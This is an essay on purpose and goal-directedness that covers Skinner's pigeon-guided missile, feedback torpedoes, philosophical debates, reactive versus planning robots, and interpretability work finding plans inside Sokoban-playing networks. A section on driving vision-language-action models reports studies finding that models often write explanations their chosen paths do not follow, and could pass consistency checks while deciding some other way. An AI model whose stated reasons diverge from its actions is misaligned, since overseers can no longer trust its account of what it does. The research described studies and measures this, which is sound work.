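A laboratory rat may press a lever for pellets, whatever the psychologist hopes to learn from it. During the Second World War, American psychologists led by B. F. Skinner trained pigeons for a task in which the reward had even less to do with the trainers' aim. The pigeons pecked at a picture and got grain, and the trainers wanted to use the pecks to steer a missile into a ship. Skinner described the project in *Pigeons in a Pelican* (1960).

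### Steering by pecking

The Pelican was a glider bomb that the American military was still developing. Its guidance equipment left no room for explosives, so it was named after the bird whose beak can hold more than its belly.

A lens in the nose projected an image of the scene ahead onto a translucent plate. A pigeon in a tight jacket sat behind the plate and pecked at the target in the image. Each peck briefly jarred open four air valves at the edges of the plate. A peck in the middle let in equal amounts of air on all sides. If the target drifted off-centre by as little as a quarter of an inch, the bird's pecks followed it, more air came in on one side, and the difference in pressure sent a correction to the missile's controls.

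The nose had room for three pigeons, each with its own lens and plate, so that two could outvote one that paused or made a mistake. If two ships were in view, the birds might choose different targets, so Skinner and his colleagues worked out a system that punished the bird in the minority, which would then switch to the others' ship.

The trainers released a few grains onto the plate after some of the pecks. By adjusting how often they did this, they got the birds to peck for minutes without grain, longer than a missile's flight could require. One pigeon held a simulated missile on a street intersection in an aerial map for five minutes, although a pause of a second or two would have lost the target.

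The government's Office of Scientific Research and Development paid for some of this work in 1943 but refused to extend the contract in January 1944. Skinner's team then took a live pigeon in a box to a committee of leading scientists. When one of them blocked the projector's beam, the bird stopped pecking instantly, then started again within a fraction of a second when the image returned. The committee was amused and turned the project down. The Navy later revived the research under the name ORCON, for "organic control". Some of the wartime pigeons still struck their old target correctly after six years without practice.

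The engineers' purpose was to sink ships. The device, including its pigeons, had the narrower purpose of closing on whatever matched the image used in training. The pigeon's own purpose, if it had one, was to get grain. A perfect run in the laboratory sank no ships, but that made it no less successful for the pigeon.

It is not even certain that the pigeons pecked in order to get grain. As Heyes and Dickinson's example of the omission schedule showed, pigeons will peck at things that predict grain without pecking in order to get it. Skinner's birds did have to peck to receive grain, but their trainers wanted them to keep pecking when none came, which is close to deliberately building a habit. Only a devaluation test could have shown whether the birds pecked to get the grain.

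Skinner also repeats a story about gulls from the First World War. British submarines in the English Channel released food, and gulls learned to follow submarines, including German ones. Observers on shore could then look for submarines by watching for flocks of gulls. The gulls were helping to defend the coast, though they were only after food.

### Purpose as feedback

A homing torpedo turns when its target turns, without a pigeon to guide it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that this was enough to give it a purpose. Their essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

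Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. A clock serves a purpose, but its movement isn't directed at any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose too, but it works just as well when somebody fires it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is different because aiming at a target is part of how it works.

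It works by *negative feedback*: signals from the goal tell the object how far off it is, and the object acts to reduce the error. Suppose a torpedo listens for a ship's propellers. The error is the angle between the torpedo's heading and the direction of the noise, positive if the noise is to the right. Once a second, the torpedo turns by a fixed fraction *k* of the error:

turn = k × error

If the ship is far away and not moving, the direction of the noise hardly changes during the turn, so

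new error = error − k × error = (1 − k) × error

With *k* = 0.5 and the noise 40° to the right, the error halves each second, from 40° to 20°, 10°, 5° and 2.5°. The same rule fails if the torpedo turns too sharply. With *k* = 2.5, the error goes from 40° to −60°, 90° and −135°, so the torpedo swings further off course with every correction.

Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this failure to a symptom of disease in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When a patient with this disease lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Skinner's pigeons had already kept a simulator steadily on a moving target when one of the scientists who reviewed his data predicted that their signals would make the missile swing in this way.

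A moving ship causes a different difficulty. Suppose the direction of the noise shifts another 6° to the right each second. With *k* = 0.5,

new error = 0.5 × error + 6°

and the error goes from 40° to 26°, 19° and 15.5°, and settles at 12°. At that point each turn of 6° only makes up for the ship's movement, so the torpedo always points behind the ship. A cat avoids this by running towards the place where the mouse is going to be. Rosenblueth and colleagues put such predictive behaviour in a higher class, which some machines also reach.

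The steering rule contains an angle and a fraction, but nothing that represents a sunken ship. If the ship tows a noisemaker on a long cable, the torpedo turns towards the noisemaker and the error shrinks as usual. The torpedo reaches its goal under the feedback definition, but it does not achieve the engineers' purpose of sinking the ship.

### Goals that are not there

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that a purpose can concern something absent or nonexistent. A prospector may spend years looking for a gold mine that is only a legend. No signal from the mine can correct his course, so feedback from the goal can't be what gives his search its purpose. Taylor also thought the definitions given by Rosenblueth and colleagues were too broad. They had defined behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings,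 and he pointed out that a still object would then "behave" whenever other things moved around it. He held that purposes depend on desires and beliefs, though not always conscious ones.

The torpedo does badly by Taylor's standard. If the ship stops its engines, the torpedo has no error left to correct. A desert ant does better, because her home vector can send her to search where there is no nest.

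In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reports one of the arguments they made in reply, that a weapon could be organised in a way that makes it kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. This is a good reason to separate what a machine steers towards from what its maker intended, but it does not help with the prospector case.

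*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) traces the dispute to the charge that talk of purpose was superfluous, since ordinary causes could explain everything the machines did. That charge is weaker, because Rosenblueth and colleagues agreed that the torpedo's movements have ordinary causes and said that purpose, as they defined it, is compatible with determinism. We can explain every turn of the rudder by its causes and still want to know what the turns have in common.

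Later philosophers tried to handle absent goals by asking what a system *would* do. Tugby discusses Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at a mousehole when no mouse comes out. The cat would chase a mouse if one appeared, but that isn't enough to show that it is after a mouse. It would also go for a bowl of cream, and it isn't waiting for cream. If its owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared, the cat would leave the mouse alone, though it is hunting mice now. Saying that the cat would catch the mouse if nothing got in the way doesn't help if "in the way" covers anything that would stop the cat from catching it, because the statement is then true of everything and explains nothing.

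Another repair is to require an inner representation of the goal, which can exist when the goal does not. Tugby objects that simple goal-directed systems can hardly have such a representation. This is a serious problem for a theory meant to cover kidneys, falcons and heat-seeking missiles. But if the question is what a machine represents, it may be correct to say that the torpedo steers towards something without representing it as a goal.

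### Pendulums that pass the test

Taylor also complained that too many things satisfy the definition, and this problem has been just as hard to resolve. The philosopher Ernest Nagel added conditions to exclude things like the marble in a bowl, and in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tests several versions of these conditions on pendulums.

Suppose at least two independent factors must govern a goal-directed system. This rules out an ideal pendulum, but not one that hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Requiring two independent forces that restore the goal state rules out the rubber-band pendulum, but not a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it. Requiring the two forces to work in coordination rules out the magnetic pendulum, but also a standard example of a goal-directed system. A mammal's kidneys and muscles together keep the water content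 of its blood at about 90%, yet each responds only to the blood, not to the other.

Nagel later proposed that the balance between disturbance and correction must come from how the system is put together. For example, a governor regulates a steam engine's speed only while it is connected to the engine. Bedau replies that a marble depends on its bowl in the same way, since it stops returning to the middle if somebody smashes the bowl.

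Bedau blames these failures on the attempt to define goals without mentioning value. A steady water balance keeps a mammal alive, but a marble gains nothing by resting at the bottom of a bowl. If a goal has to be good for the system that pursues it, a torpedo has no goal of its own, because reaching the ship destroys the torpedo and any benefit goes to the navy.

Okasha explains that for the biologist Ernst Mayr, the source of a goal is inside the organism. An evolved programme that encodes the endpoint makes a process goal-directed, and feedback only makes it more precise. Nagel objected that the knee reflex also follows a programme, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. He also objected that we cannot see the programme when we judge that an animal is pursuing a goal. Okasha rightly finds this second objection weak, because how we recognise a goal is a different matter from what makes it one.

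### Where the purpose comes from

A homing torpedo's purpose of sinking ships comes from people. If the war ends while the torpedo is still running, the crew that fired it may wish they could call it back, but its steering rule stays the same. The engineers' intentions explain why the torpedo exists, but they do not keep it on the right target. If the loudest propellers nearby belong to the submarine that fired it, the torpedo may turn round and head for them.

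The philosopher Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that for a purpose to belong to the system itself, a state inside the system must cause behaviour *because of* what the state means. A state can have a meaning and cause behaviour without the meaning making any difference. A soprano's high note can shatter a glass, and the word she is singing has a meaning, but the glass would break whatever the word meant.

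On this account, a state's meaning starts from what it indicates. Some state of the pigeon's brain occurs when the target's image is at a particular place on the plate, and some voltage in the torpedo when the noise is to the right. Dretske asks how each state came to cause the movement it causes.

The pigeon learned to peck at the target's image. Pecks there brought grain and pecks elsewhere did not, which strengthened the link between the brain state indicating the image's position and a peck at that position. If the state had occurred at random, pecking in response to it would have brought grain no more often than pecking anywhere else, and the link would not have grown stronger. The bird therefore pecks there partly because of what the state indicates.

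An engineer connected the torpedo's wires as she did because she knew what the voltage indicated, so the voltage's meaning affects the torpedo only through her knowledge. A worker who had joined the same wires by accident would have made a torpedo that steered just as well. Dretske treats instinct in much the same way. Natural selection explains why there are wasps with a certain response, but an individual wasp has that response because of her genes, regardless of what the internal state that triggers it has indicated in her own lifetime.

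Engineers could, however, copy a trained pigeon's connections into a machine. The machine would peck exactly as the bird does, but by Dretske's standard only the bird would be pecking because of what its states mean. This seems odd if we want to explain what the two are doing now. Dretske can reply that he is explaining how the connections came about, and that the bird differs from the machine as a real banknote differs from a perfect forgery, only in where it came from. The reply is consistent, but it means that watching a system's behaviour or examining its present mechanism could not show whether its purpose is its own or borrowed.

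Whether Skinner designed the pigeon's response is also open to question. He decided which pecks would earn grain, but he did not choose the connections in its brain. The grain strengthened whichever connections went with successful pecks, and he didn't need to know which they were.

So, unlike the torpedo, the pigeon meets Dretske's standard. But its brain state indicates only an image on a plate, and no ship played any part in its training. The argument also doesn't show that the bird represents the grain. Dretske would say that it pecks for grain because grain is the reward that built the link. As in Millikan's eyeblink example, a purpose can be the animal's own, in the sense that it came from the animal's learning, without being a goal that the animal represents.

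Dretske draws the line between learning and wiring, so a machine that learns could fall on the same side as the pigeon. The pigeon researcher Edward Wasserman told the magazine Nautilus that computers became smart when people trained them the way they trained pigeons. If a torpedo started with random connections between its microphones and its rudder, and kept those that earned a reward, then by Dretske's argument it would have as good a claim to its own purpose as the bird has. But the purpose would depend on what earned the reward. If the engineers rewarded the torpedo for getting closer to the noise, it would learn to chase noise, and a ship towing a noisemaker could still fool it.

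## Robots and driverless cars: steering by reaction and by plan

A homing torpedo only has to steer towards a noise, but a robot in an office or a car in traffic has to reach a destination without hitting anything. Engineers have long disagreed about how much of the world such a machine must represent, and whether it must represent its goal at all.

### Shakey's plans

Between 1966 and 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot with a camera and bump sensors. It worked in a few carefully lit rooms containing large painted blocks. Its computer represented these rooms as statements, such as "the robot is in room A" and "the box is in room B".

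An operator gave Shakey a goal as another statement, such as "the box is in room A". A program called STRIPS then searched for a plan. For each action, it stored what had to be true beforehand and what the action would change. In simplified form:

| Action | What must be true first | What becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| Go from A to B | Robot in A | Robot in B |
| Push the box from B to A | Robot in B, box in B | Robot in A, box in A |

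Pushing the box would achieve the goal, but the robot has to be in room B to do it. Going from A to B would put the robot there, so the plan, which nobody had to write in advance, is to go to B and then push the box to A.

Shakey represented its goal, because its program used a statement of the goal to select actions. The program checked whether the box was already in room A, and if it was, there was nothing to plan and the robot stayed where it was. The digger wasp that sealed an empty burrow had no such check. But Shakey had no statement of why anyone wanted the box moved. If the operator needed it to prop open a door, and somebody had since taken the door off its hinges, Shakey would still have pushed the box into room A.

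Shakey's plans depended on the accuracy of its model, so a plan could fail if somebody moved the box after Shakey had last looked. The designers gave it routines for checking its progress and planning again, but seeing and planning were slow, and the rooms were far tidier than an ordinary office.

### Brooks's layers

In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took the opposite approach. He first built a robot that could only avoid things, then added more abilities on top. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* quotes his description of Allen, the first of these robots. With only its bottom layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurried away. A second layer, "wander", sent it in a new random direction about every ten seconds. With a third, "explore", it picked a distant spot and headed there.

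Each layer consists of small modules that pass simple messages along wires. A higher layer overrides a lower one by tapping into one of these wires and replacing the message there with its own. When the higher layer stops sending, the lower layer's message gets through again. The lower layer needs no information about the higher one and keeps working if that layer breaks.

Suppose "explore" has picked a spot 10 m to the east. Its heading replaces the random one from "wander", so the robot sets off east. In the bottom layer, everything that the sonar detects counts as a push away from it, which grows as the robot gets closer. For example,

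push = 1 / distance²

with the distance in metres. The robot adds this push to the pull towards its chosen spot, which has a strength of 1. Write both as amounts east and north, and put a chair ahead of the robot and to its left, at 45 degrees. When the chair is 2 m away, the sum is

(1, 0) + (−0.18, −0.18) = (0.82, −0.18)

so the robot veers 12 degrees to the right. If the chair were 1 m away at the same angle, the sum would be

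(1, 0) + (−0.71, −0.71) = (0.29, −0.71)

and the robot would turn 68 degrees to the right. Once it has passed the chair, the push fades. Meanwhile "explore" has been measuring the robot's movements from its wheels. If the detour has taken the robot 3 m east and 1 m south, the spot is now 7 m east and 1 m north, and "explore" sends a new heading 8 degrees to the left of east. If someone steps right in front of the robot, a separate module in the bottom layer stops the motors, whatever heading the upper layers are sending.

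This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how the robot can get round a chair without modelling it or planning a detour. Shakey would have had to add the chair to its model and work out a new path.

### Can a robot do without representations?

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) turned this way of building robots into an argument about intelligence. Engineers usually divided a robot into separate parts for seeing, modelling the world, planning and acting, but Brooks divided it into activities, each with its own connection from sensors to motors. He argued that a robot that keeps looking at the world doesn't need to store a copy of it, which would soon go out of date anyway.

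Brooks also argued from evolution that reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can act and react. Life took billions of years to produce animals that could move and react well, and comparatively little time after that to produce language and expert knowledge. This argument is weak because the time evolution took to produce an ability is a poor guide to how hard it is for an engineer to build. Brooks made a stronger, more practical complaint that researchers who gave their programs a tidy description of a room had already done much of the difficult work themselves.

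In a later passage, quoted in a historical study also called *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks allowed partial models of the world but rejected explicit representations of goals inside the machine. That rejection is hard to reconcile with the robot Allen, whose "explore" layer keeps track of where a chosen spot lies and uses this to set the robot's heading, much as a desert ant uses a stored vector to a feeder. By Millikan's standard, this record of the spot's location is a simple representation of a goal.

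Zipoli Caiani (2022), in *Intelligence involves intensionality*, argues more generally that a proper explanation of purposeful, flexible behaviour must say how the agent represents its goal. This claim is about explanation, and he leaves open whether anything inside the agent, such as a robot, corresponds to that representation.

### Kirsh's reply

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) answered Brooks in the same journal issue with *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*. He took Brooks to be claiming that 97% of human activity needs no concepts, and he agreed that people can do a surprising amount without them. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, you can see whether a piece fits, and a correct piece never spoils a later move, so you don't have to think ahead. You can also try a piece in the gap to find out which feature matters.

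This works only if the situation contains enough cues, and if a bad move doesn't lead to something you can't undo. Kirsh listed five kinds of activity where perceptible cues are not enough:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour you have to predict;
- preparing for things you can't yet perceive, such as a future danger;
- using advice or a recipe that somebody has stated in general terms;
- solving problems, such as making room in a refrigerator for a new pot;
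- creative activity, including much of our use of language.

Many tasks combine reaction and planning. Somebody making tea can pour and stir by reacting, but has to think about how many guests there are to put out enough cups. Kirsh wrote that he often drove home on autopilot, but at one junction he had to choose between the highway and Torrey Pines Boulevard. He couldn't decide from what he could see there, so he had to think about what each road would be like.

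Kirsh also argued that an agent copes better with failure if it understands why its rules work. When the usual fixes don't mend a radio, a good repairer works out what could be causing the fault. A robot with a fixed list of fixes can only try the next one or give up. The repairer understands why the fixes work, but may have no idea why the owner wants the radio.

Kirsh's case is weaker for a robot retracing its path by sight. He thought the robot would need a record of each scene that did not depend on its point of view, because the scene would look different on the way back, but engineers have since found a simpler method.

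### Robots that go home like insects

In 2024, Tom van Dijk, Christophe De Wagter and Guido de Croon of Delft University of Technology reported in *Science Robotics* that a 56-gram drone could find its way back along routes of up to 100 m. On the way out, the drone stores a series of heavily compressed panoramic images and the distance and direction from each to the next. On the way back, it uses path integration, as desert ants do, to get close to each place where it stored an image. It then compares what it sees with that image and moves to reduce the difference, which removes the error built up during path integration.

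The researchers saved memory by spacing the images as far apart as the drone's path integration allowed. The whole record took less than 20 bytes per metre, so a route of 100 m needs less than

100 × 20 = 2,000 bytes

which is about the size of a page of plain text. Since a panorama shows the view in every direction, the drone doesn't need Kirsh's more abstract record to recognise a place on the way back.

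The bee researcher MaBouDi describes a newer system, Bee-Nav, in which small robots leave home and return using a compact neural network as their memory. He suggests such methods could help drones in forests, tunnels and collapsed buildings, where satellite navigation is unreliable.

The Delft drone uses a representation of the next place on its route to guide its movements. That is more representation than Brooks wanted in a machine but much less than Shakey had. The drone can get home without any record of what home is for, and it would fly back the same way if its charger were gone.

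### Where a driverless car keeps its destination

A driverless car has to plan, as Shakey did, and react, as Allen did. In a common design, a route planner searches a road map for the quickest way to the passenger's destination. If the river road takes 6 minutes and the hill road takes 9, it chooses the river road unless that road is marked as closed.

The planner then passes on a short instruction, such as "turn right at the next junction". A prediction stage estimates what nearby cars and pedestrians are likely to do over the next few seconds, and a driving policy chooses the car's path for that time, which may involve comparing the likely results of several paths. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a pedestrian will step out, and the designers have given a collision a penalty of 1,000 and slowing down a penalty of 5. Driving on has an expected penalty of 100, so the car slows down. This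 is goal-directed control over a few seconds, though the car may need no record of where it is going in an hour.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an industry shift towards "end-to-end" systems, in which a single trained network turns camera images into a path for the car. The network's outputs alone don't show whether it predicts and plans internally or has only learned which path usually goes with which scene. Researchers have looked for plans inside networks trained on puzzles, where it is easier to tell what would count as a plan.

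Even an end-to-end car usually gets its directions from outside the driving model. The NVIDIA model can take navigation instructions as text, along with camera images and a record of the car's recent movement, and produces 64 points for the car to follow over the next 6.4 seconds. The destination can stay in the route planner.

A driving policy can therefore drive well while ignoring its instructions. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested driving models on unusual situations, such as road closures and accidents. They scored each path from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert. Most models averaged around 4, the score for a reasonable path that ignores the instruction, such as going straight when the instruction was to turn right. An average near 4 could also come from a mix of better and worse paths,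 but the researchers list ignored instructions among the models' most common failures.

### The flooded lane

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo driverless taxi with no one inside came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 miles per hour. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept it away. Nobody was hurt.

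MaBouDi uses this incident to argue that intelligence depends on knowing what to notice and when to act, which bees do well. But the car did detect the water. It responded by slowing down, which is right for a large puddle but was wrong for this flood. By Kirsh's standard, reacting is not enough here, because a car that drives into deep water can't undo the mistake by trying something else.

The car may have had a fixed response to water, without predicting what would happen next, or it may have predicted the result of driving on but underestimated the depth. The recall report does not favour either explanation, because its section for the cause is blank.

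Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the affected software. As an interim measure, it used weather information and map changes to restrict when and where its cars could drive if there was a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA (2026) wrote in its acknowledgement that the final remedy was still being developed. The interim measure can keep a car away from a flood, but it does not improve what the car does when it meets one. People at Waymo worked out which trips were not worth the risk, and the cars followed the new limits.

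### Cars that write out their reasons

Some driving models, called vision-language-action models, write a short explanation before they produce a path. An example is "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead". If the explanation helps to choose the path, engineers could check the car's reasons and correct them. But the network may instead choose the path from the camera images alone and write a plausible sentence alongside it.

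*Alpamayo-R1* reports that its model planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a similar model that produced only a path. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters with other vehicles. These benefits are substantial, but they could occur even if the written explanations had no effect on the choice of path, because training a network to write them could also train it to pick out the relevant parts of a scene.

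Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested the same model on 1,996 driving scenes. Its path was on average 11.8% closer to the human driver's when they let it write its explanation than when they stopped it after one token (a word or piece of a word). They acknowledge that cutting the explanation short changes more than the reasoning, because the model also does less computation before it produces a path.

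They also added noise, fog, darkness or glare to the images. When this changed the explanation, the path moved by 21.8 m on average, compared with 4.1 m when the explanation stayed the same. These distances combine the differences at all 64 points on the path. If every point had moved equally, 21.8 m would mean a shift of

21.8 / √64 ≈ 2.7 m

at each point. A changed explanation could therefore be a useful warning that something is wrong. It doesn't show that the words steer the car, since fog can change what the network detects and so alter both the explanation and the path.

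### Changing the words but not the road

Researchers can separate these possibilities by keeping the images the same and changing only the text. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), if a path depends on the reasoning, removing an important object from the text should change the path in a predictable way, while changing an irrelevant detail should not affect it.

An early study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), removed reasoning during training instead. It found that models planned much worse without navigation instructions and information about the car's own motion, but only slightly worse without written reasoning. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, point out that this compares different trained models, so it can't show whether any one model uses the text it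 has just written.

Manalu and colleagues therefore edited the text of four finished models. For example, they changed "nudge right" to "nudge left" and had the model produce a new path for the same scene. Since any change of wording might disturb the path, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They also blanked out the cameras to see how far the path could move.

Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of the NVIDIA model, responded most to the meaning of its text. Changing the decision in that text moved the path an average of 0.64 m more than paraphrasing it did, about a fifth of the 3.28 m shift caused by blanking the cameras. Another model, AutoVLA, responded more to the presence of text than to its meaning. Its path moved 0.67 m when the researchers deleted the text but only 0.11 m when they substituted a decision from another scene.

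Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited explanations matched the paths. On one set of scenes, AutoVLA went in the direction it had written in 187 of 202 cases, while Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA's path therefore matched its words more often, even though it responded less to changes in their meaning. Its words and path may agree because both come from the same images and instructions. Alpamayo-1.5's poor result may be partly due to the measure, which was based on whether the path ended to the left or right. A car that nudges right on a road bending left can still end up on the left.

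Wagner and colleagues compared steering and speed as well as direction. Depending on the model, at least one stated action differed from the path in 50% to 97% of scenarios. In one case, the written actions were to slow down and steer slightly left around a closed part of the lane, but the path went straight on at the same speed. For eight of ten models, a simple program that carried out the written actions drove better on average than the model's own path. For the other two, both Alpamayo models, the path was usually better than the written actions.

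When Wagner and colleagues hid the text from the part of Alpamayo-1.5 that produces the path, the model's average error fell slightly, from 3.30 m to 2.95 m. They also made the two Alpamayo models write nonsense, which made their driving only moderately worse. These results seem to contradict Priyadershi and Frtunikj's, but the experiments differ. Priyadershi and Frtunikj stopped an earlier version from writing, whereas Wagner and colleagues let the model write and then hid the text. They also chose rarer situations. The words may matter little even if the computation used to write them helps.

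In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory explanations for a single scene, and its path did not change. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one scene and Manalu and colleagues found some effect across hundreds. Chembu and colleagues also asked 13 models what would happen if a scene were different, for example if a green light had been red. Models that answered more of these questions correctly did not generally produce better paths, so engineers can't assume that a model that explains traffic well will also drive well.

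Training can make a driving model's stated reasons fit its actions better. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, rewarded a model when its description of the scene, its reason, its chosen manoeuvre and its path were consistent. For example, if a car changes lanes because of a fallen tree, it should stay in its lane when the tree is not there. On artificially altered images of rare situations, the trained model was 1.6 times as responsive to such changes as an existing model. But the researchers point out that a model could pass every consistency check and still choose its path in some other way, then write a reason that happens to fit.

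## Trained networks that push boxes and solve mazes

Driving models' written reasons are poor evidence of planning, but researchers have had more success looking for plans in the internal activity of networks that play simple games. Many of these networks learn from reward alone, without a simulation of the game or a procedure for searching through possible moves. This kind of training is called model-free, and one might expect it to produce only habits.

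The best evidence against this comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box in a corner is stuck there. If the corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that played on 8 × 8 boards with four boxes and four targets. It earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing one off, earned 10 more when all four were in place, and lost 0.01 for every move. If it solved a level in 30 moves without pushing any box off a target, it earned

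4 × 1 + 10 − 30 × 0.01 = 13.7

If it got one box stuck in a corner, it could still place the other three, but the game then ran until time was up, after at least 115 moves. It earned at most

3 × 1 − 115 × 0.01 = 1.85

The fatal push itself cost only 0.01, like any other move.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design in 2019. It has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network runs through its layers three times before each move, and each run is called a "tick". After 250 million moves of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels. It might have done this by planning or by using a very large stock of learned responses.

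### Reading a plan from the network

Bush and colleagues count a network as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They first looked for the sequences.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. Each probe took as input the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square. Some probes had to predict the direction in which the network would next push a box off that square, and others the direction from which the player would next step onto it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. A probe had only 32 × 5 = 160 weights and received information about only one square, so it could hardly have worked out a route by itself.

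The researchers scored each answer by combining precision (how many of a probe's "left" answers were correct, say) with recall (how many of the real "left" cases it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1. In the middle layer, the box probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. Probes given the square itself instead of the network's activity scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Probes for the player's own steps scored lower than the box probes, at about 0.80 to 0.84 in the last layer. Bush and colleagues also used probes to predict what the network would do exactly one move ahead, two moves ahead, and so on up to ten. These did little better than probes given only the board. The network seems to store its plan by location on the board rather than as a list of moves.

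Being able to read future moves does not prove that there is a plan, since someone who knew a digger wasp's routine could also predict her next steps from her current one. The researchers therefore watched how the routes changed from tick to tick. In one level, the probes first showed a box going down a corridor, the shortest way to a target. This would have blocked the corridor and cut the player off from another box. Within a few ticks, the route had changed to a longer one that left the corridor open. In other levels, two boxes started with routes to the same target, then one route switched to a different target. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. These examples were selected from levels that the researchers designed by hand, so they are better evidence of what the network can do than of how often it does it.

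The researchers also held the player still for five moves at the start of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the routes that the probes read became better predictions of what the network later did.

Extra time made the most difference in levels with a trap. In these levels, one box sits next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns a point immediately, but it blocks the corridor and loses the level. The network normally solved none of 200 such levels. When the researchers made it wait before its first move, it solved the vast majority. An observer who saw only the games without the wait would have concluded that the network takes the nearest reward.

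### Changing the plan

To find out whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and the network normally chose the short one. They then added to the network's activity numbers that, according to the probes, stood for "never" along the short route and for the right direction at the start of the long route. Depending on which layer they edited, the network took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases. When they did the same in levels where a box had two possible routes, they succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases. Random numbers of a similar size produced the long route in 28% to 34% of cases for the player and 4% to 32% for the box.

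The 200 levels of each kind were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, so the effective sample is smaller than 200. But the differences are large, and similar edits also got the network to solve trap levels without waiting. The network also began to benefit from extra time at about the stage of training when the readable routes appeared, as we would expect if it used the time to improve those routes.

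Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network trained on 10 × 10 boards by examining its *channels*. Each layer of the network has 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is the same one of those numbers taken from every square. In some channels, a high number on a square means that the network will push a box on that square in a particular direction, such as right.

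Suppose a box is on square 1 of an empty row and its target is on square 5. The network has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. When the network receives the board, a "right" channel becomes active at square 1, where the box starts, and at square 4, next to the target. Learned weights then spread the activity forwards from square 1 to square 2 and backwards from square 4 to square 3, which completes the route. Other weights let a route turn a corner, but less readily than they let it continue straight. A wall produces negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase it. If two routes leave the same box, each weakens the other until only the stronger one remains.

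To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the stored activity from the 59 channels that carry routes, and the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while wiping 37 route channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%. When they made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, the network could solve a level on a 40 × 40 board. Four other networks that they trained separately had the same kinds of channels and weights.

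The weights that extend a route encode where a box goes when the player pushes it. They form part of a *world model*, an internal representation that a system can use to predict the effects of its actions, although nobody built this model into the network.

The Sokoban network represents a box's route to a target before it makes the first push, and this representation helps to select its moves. So it has a goal representation, and its competence is not merely reactive. Each step in forming the route could be called a fixed response, since a square becomes active because its neighbour is active, but Shakey's planning program also followed fixed rules.

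A devaluation test would be hard to run on the network because its weights stay fixed after training, so it cannot learn during a game that a box on a target has become worthless. Nothing in its activity appears to represent why boxes should be on targets, either.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) used the Sokoban study to test AI systems that do research. A group of AI agents received the research question, the game and a trained network, but no internet access and none of the results. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the original paper's 11 main findings. They did best at reading the network's future moves with probes and less well at editing its plans, and they did not discover that it searches from both ends.

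This check is not fully independent, because Chung also worked on the original study and the AI models may have been trained on that paper. But other research systems built on the same kinds of model recovered at most 19% of the findings, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the group's success.

### What a capable agent must contain

Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network, and preliminary signs in a simplified Pac-Man, but they could not say whether networks learn to plan in general. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, any agent that is good at a wide range of long tasks must have learned a world model. Brooks's work on robots had suggested that such an agent could do without one.

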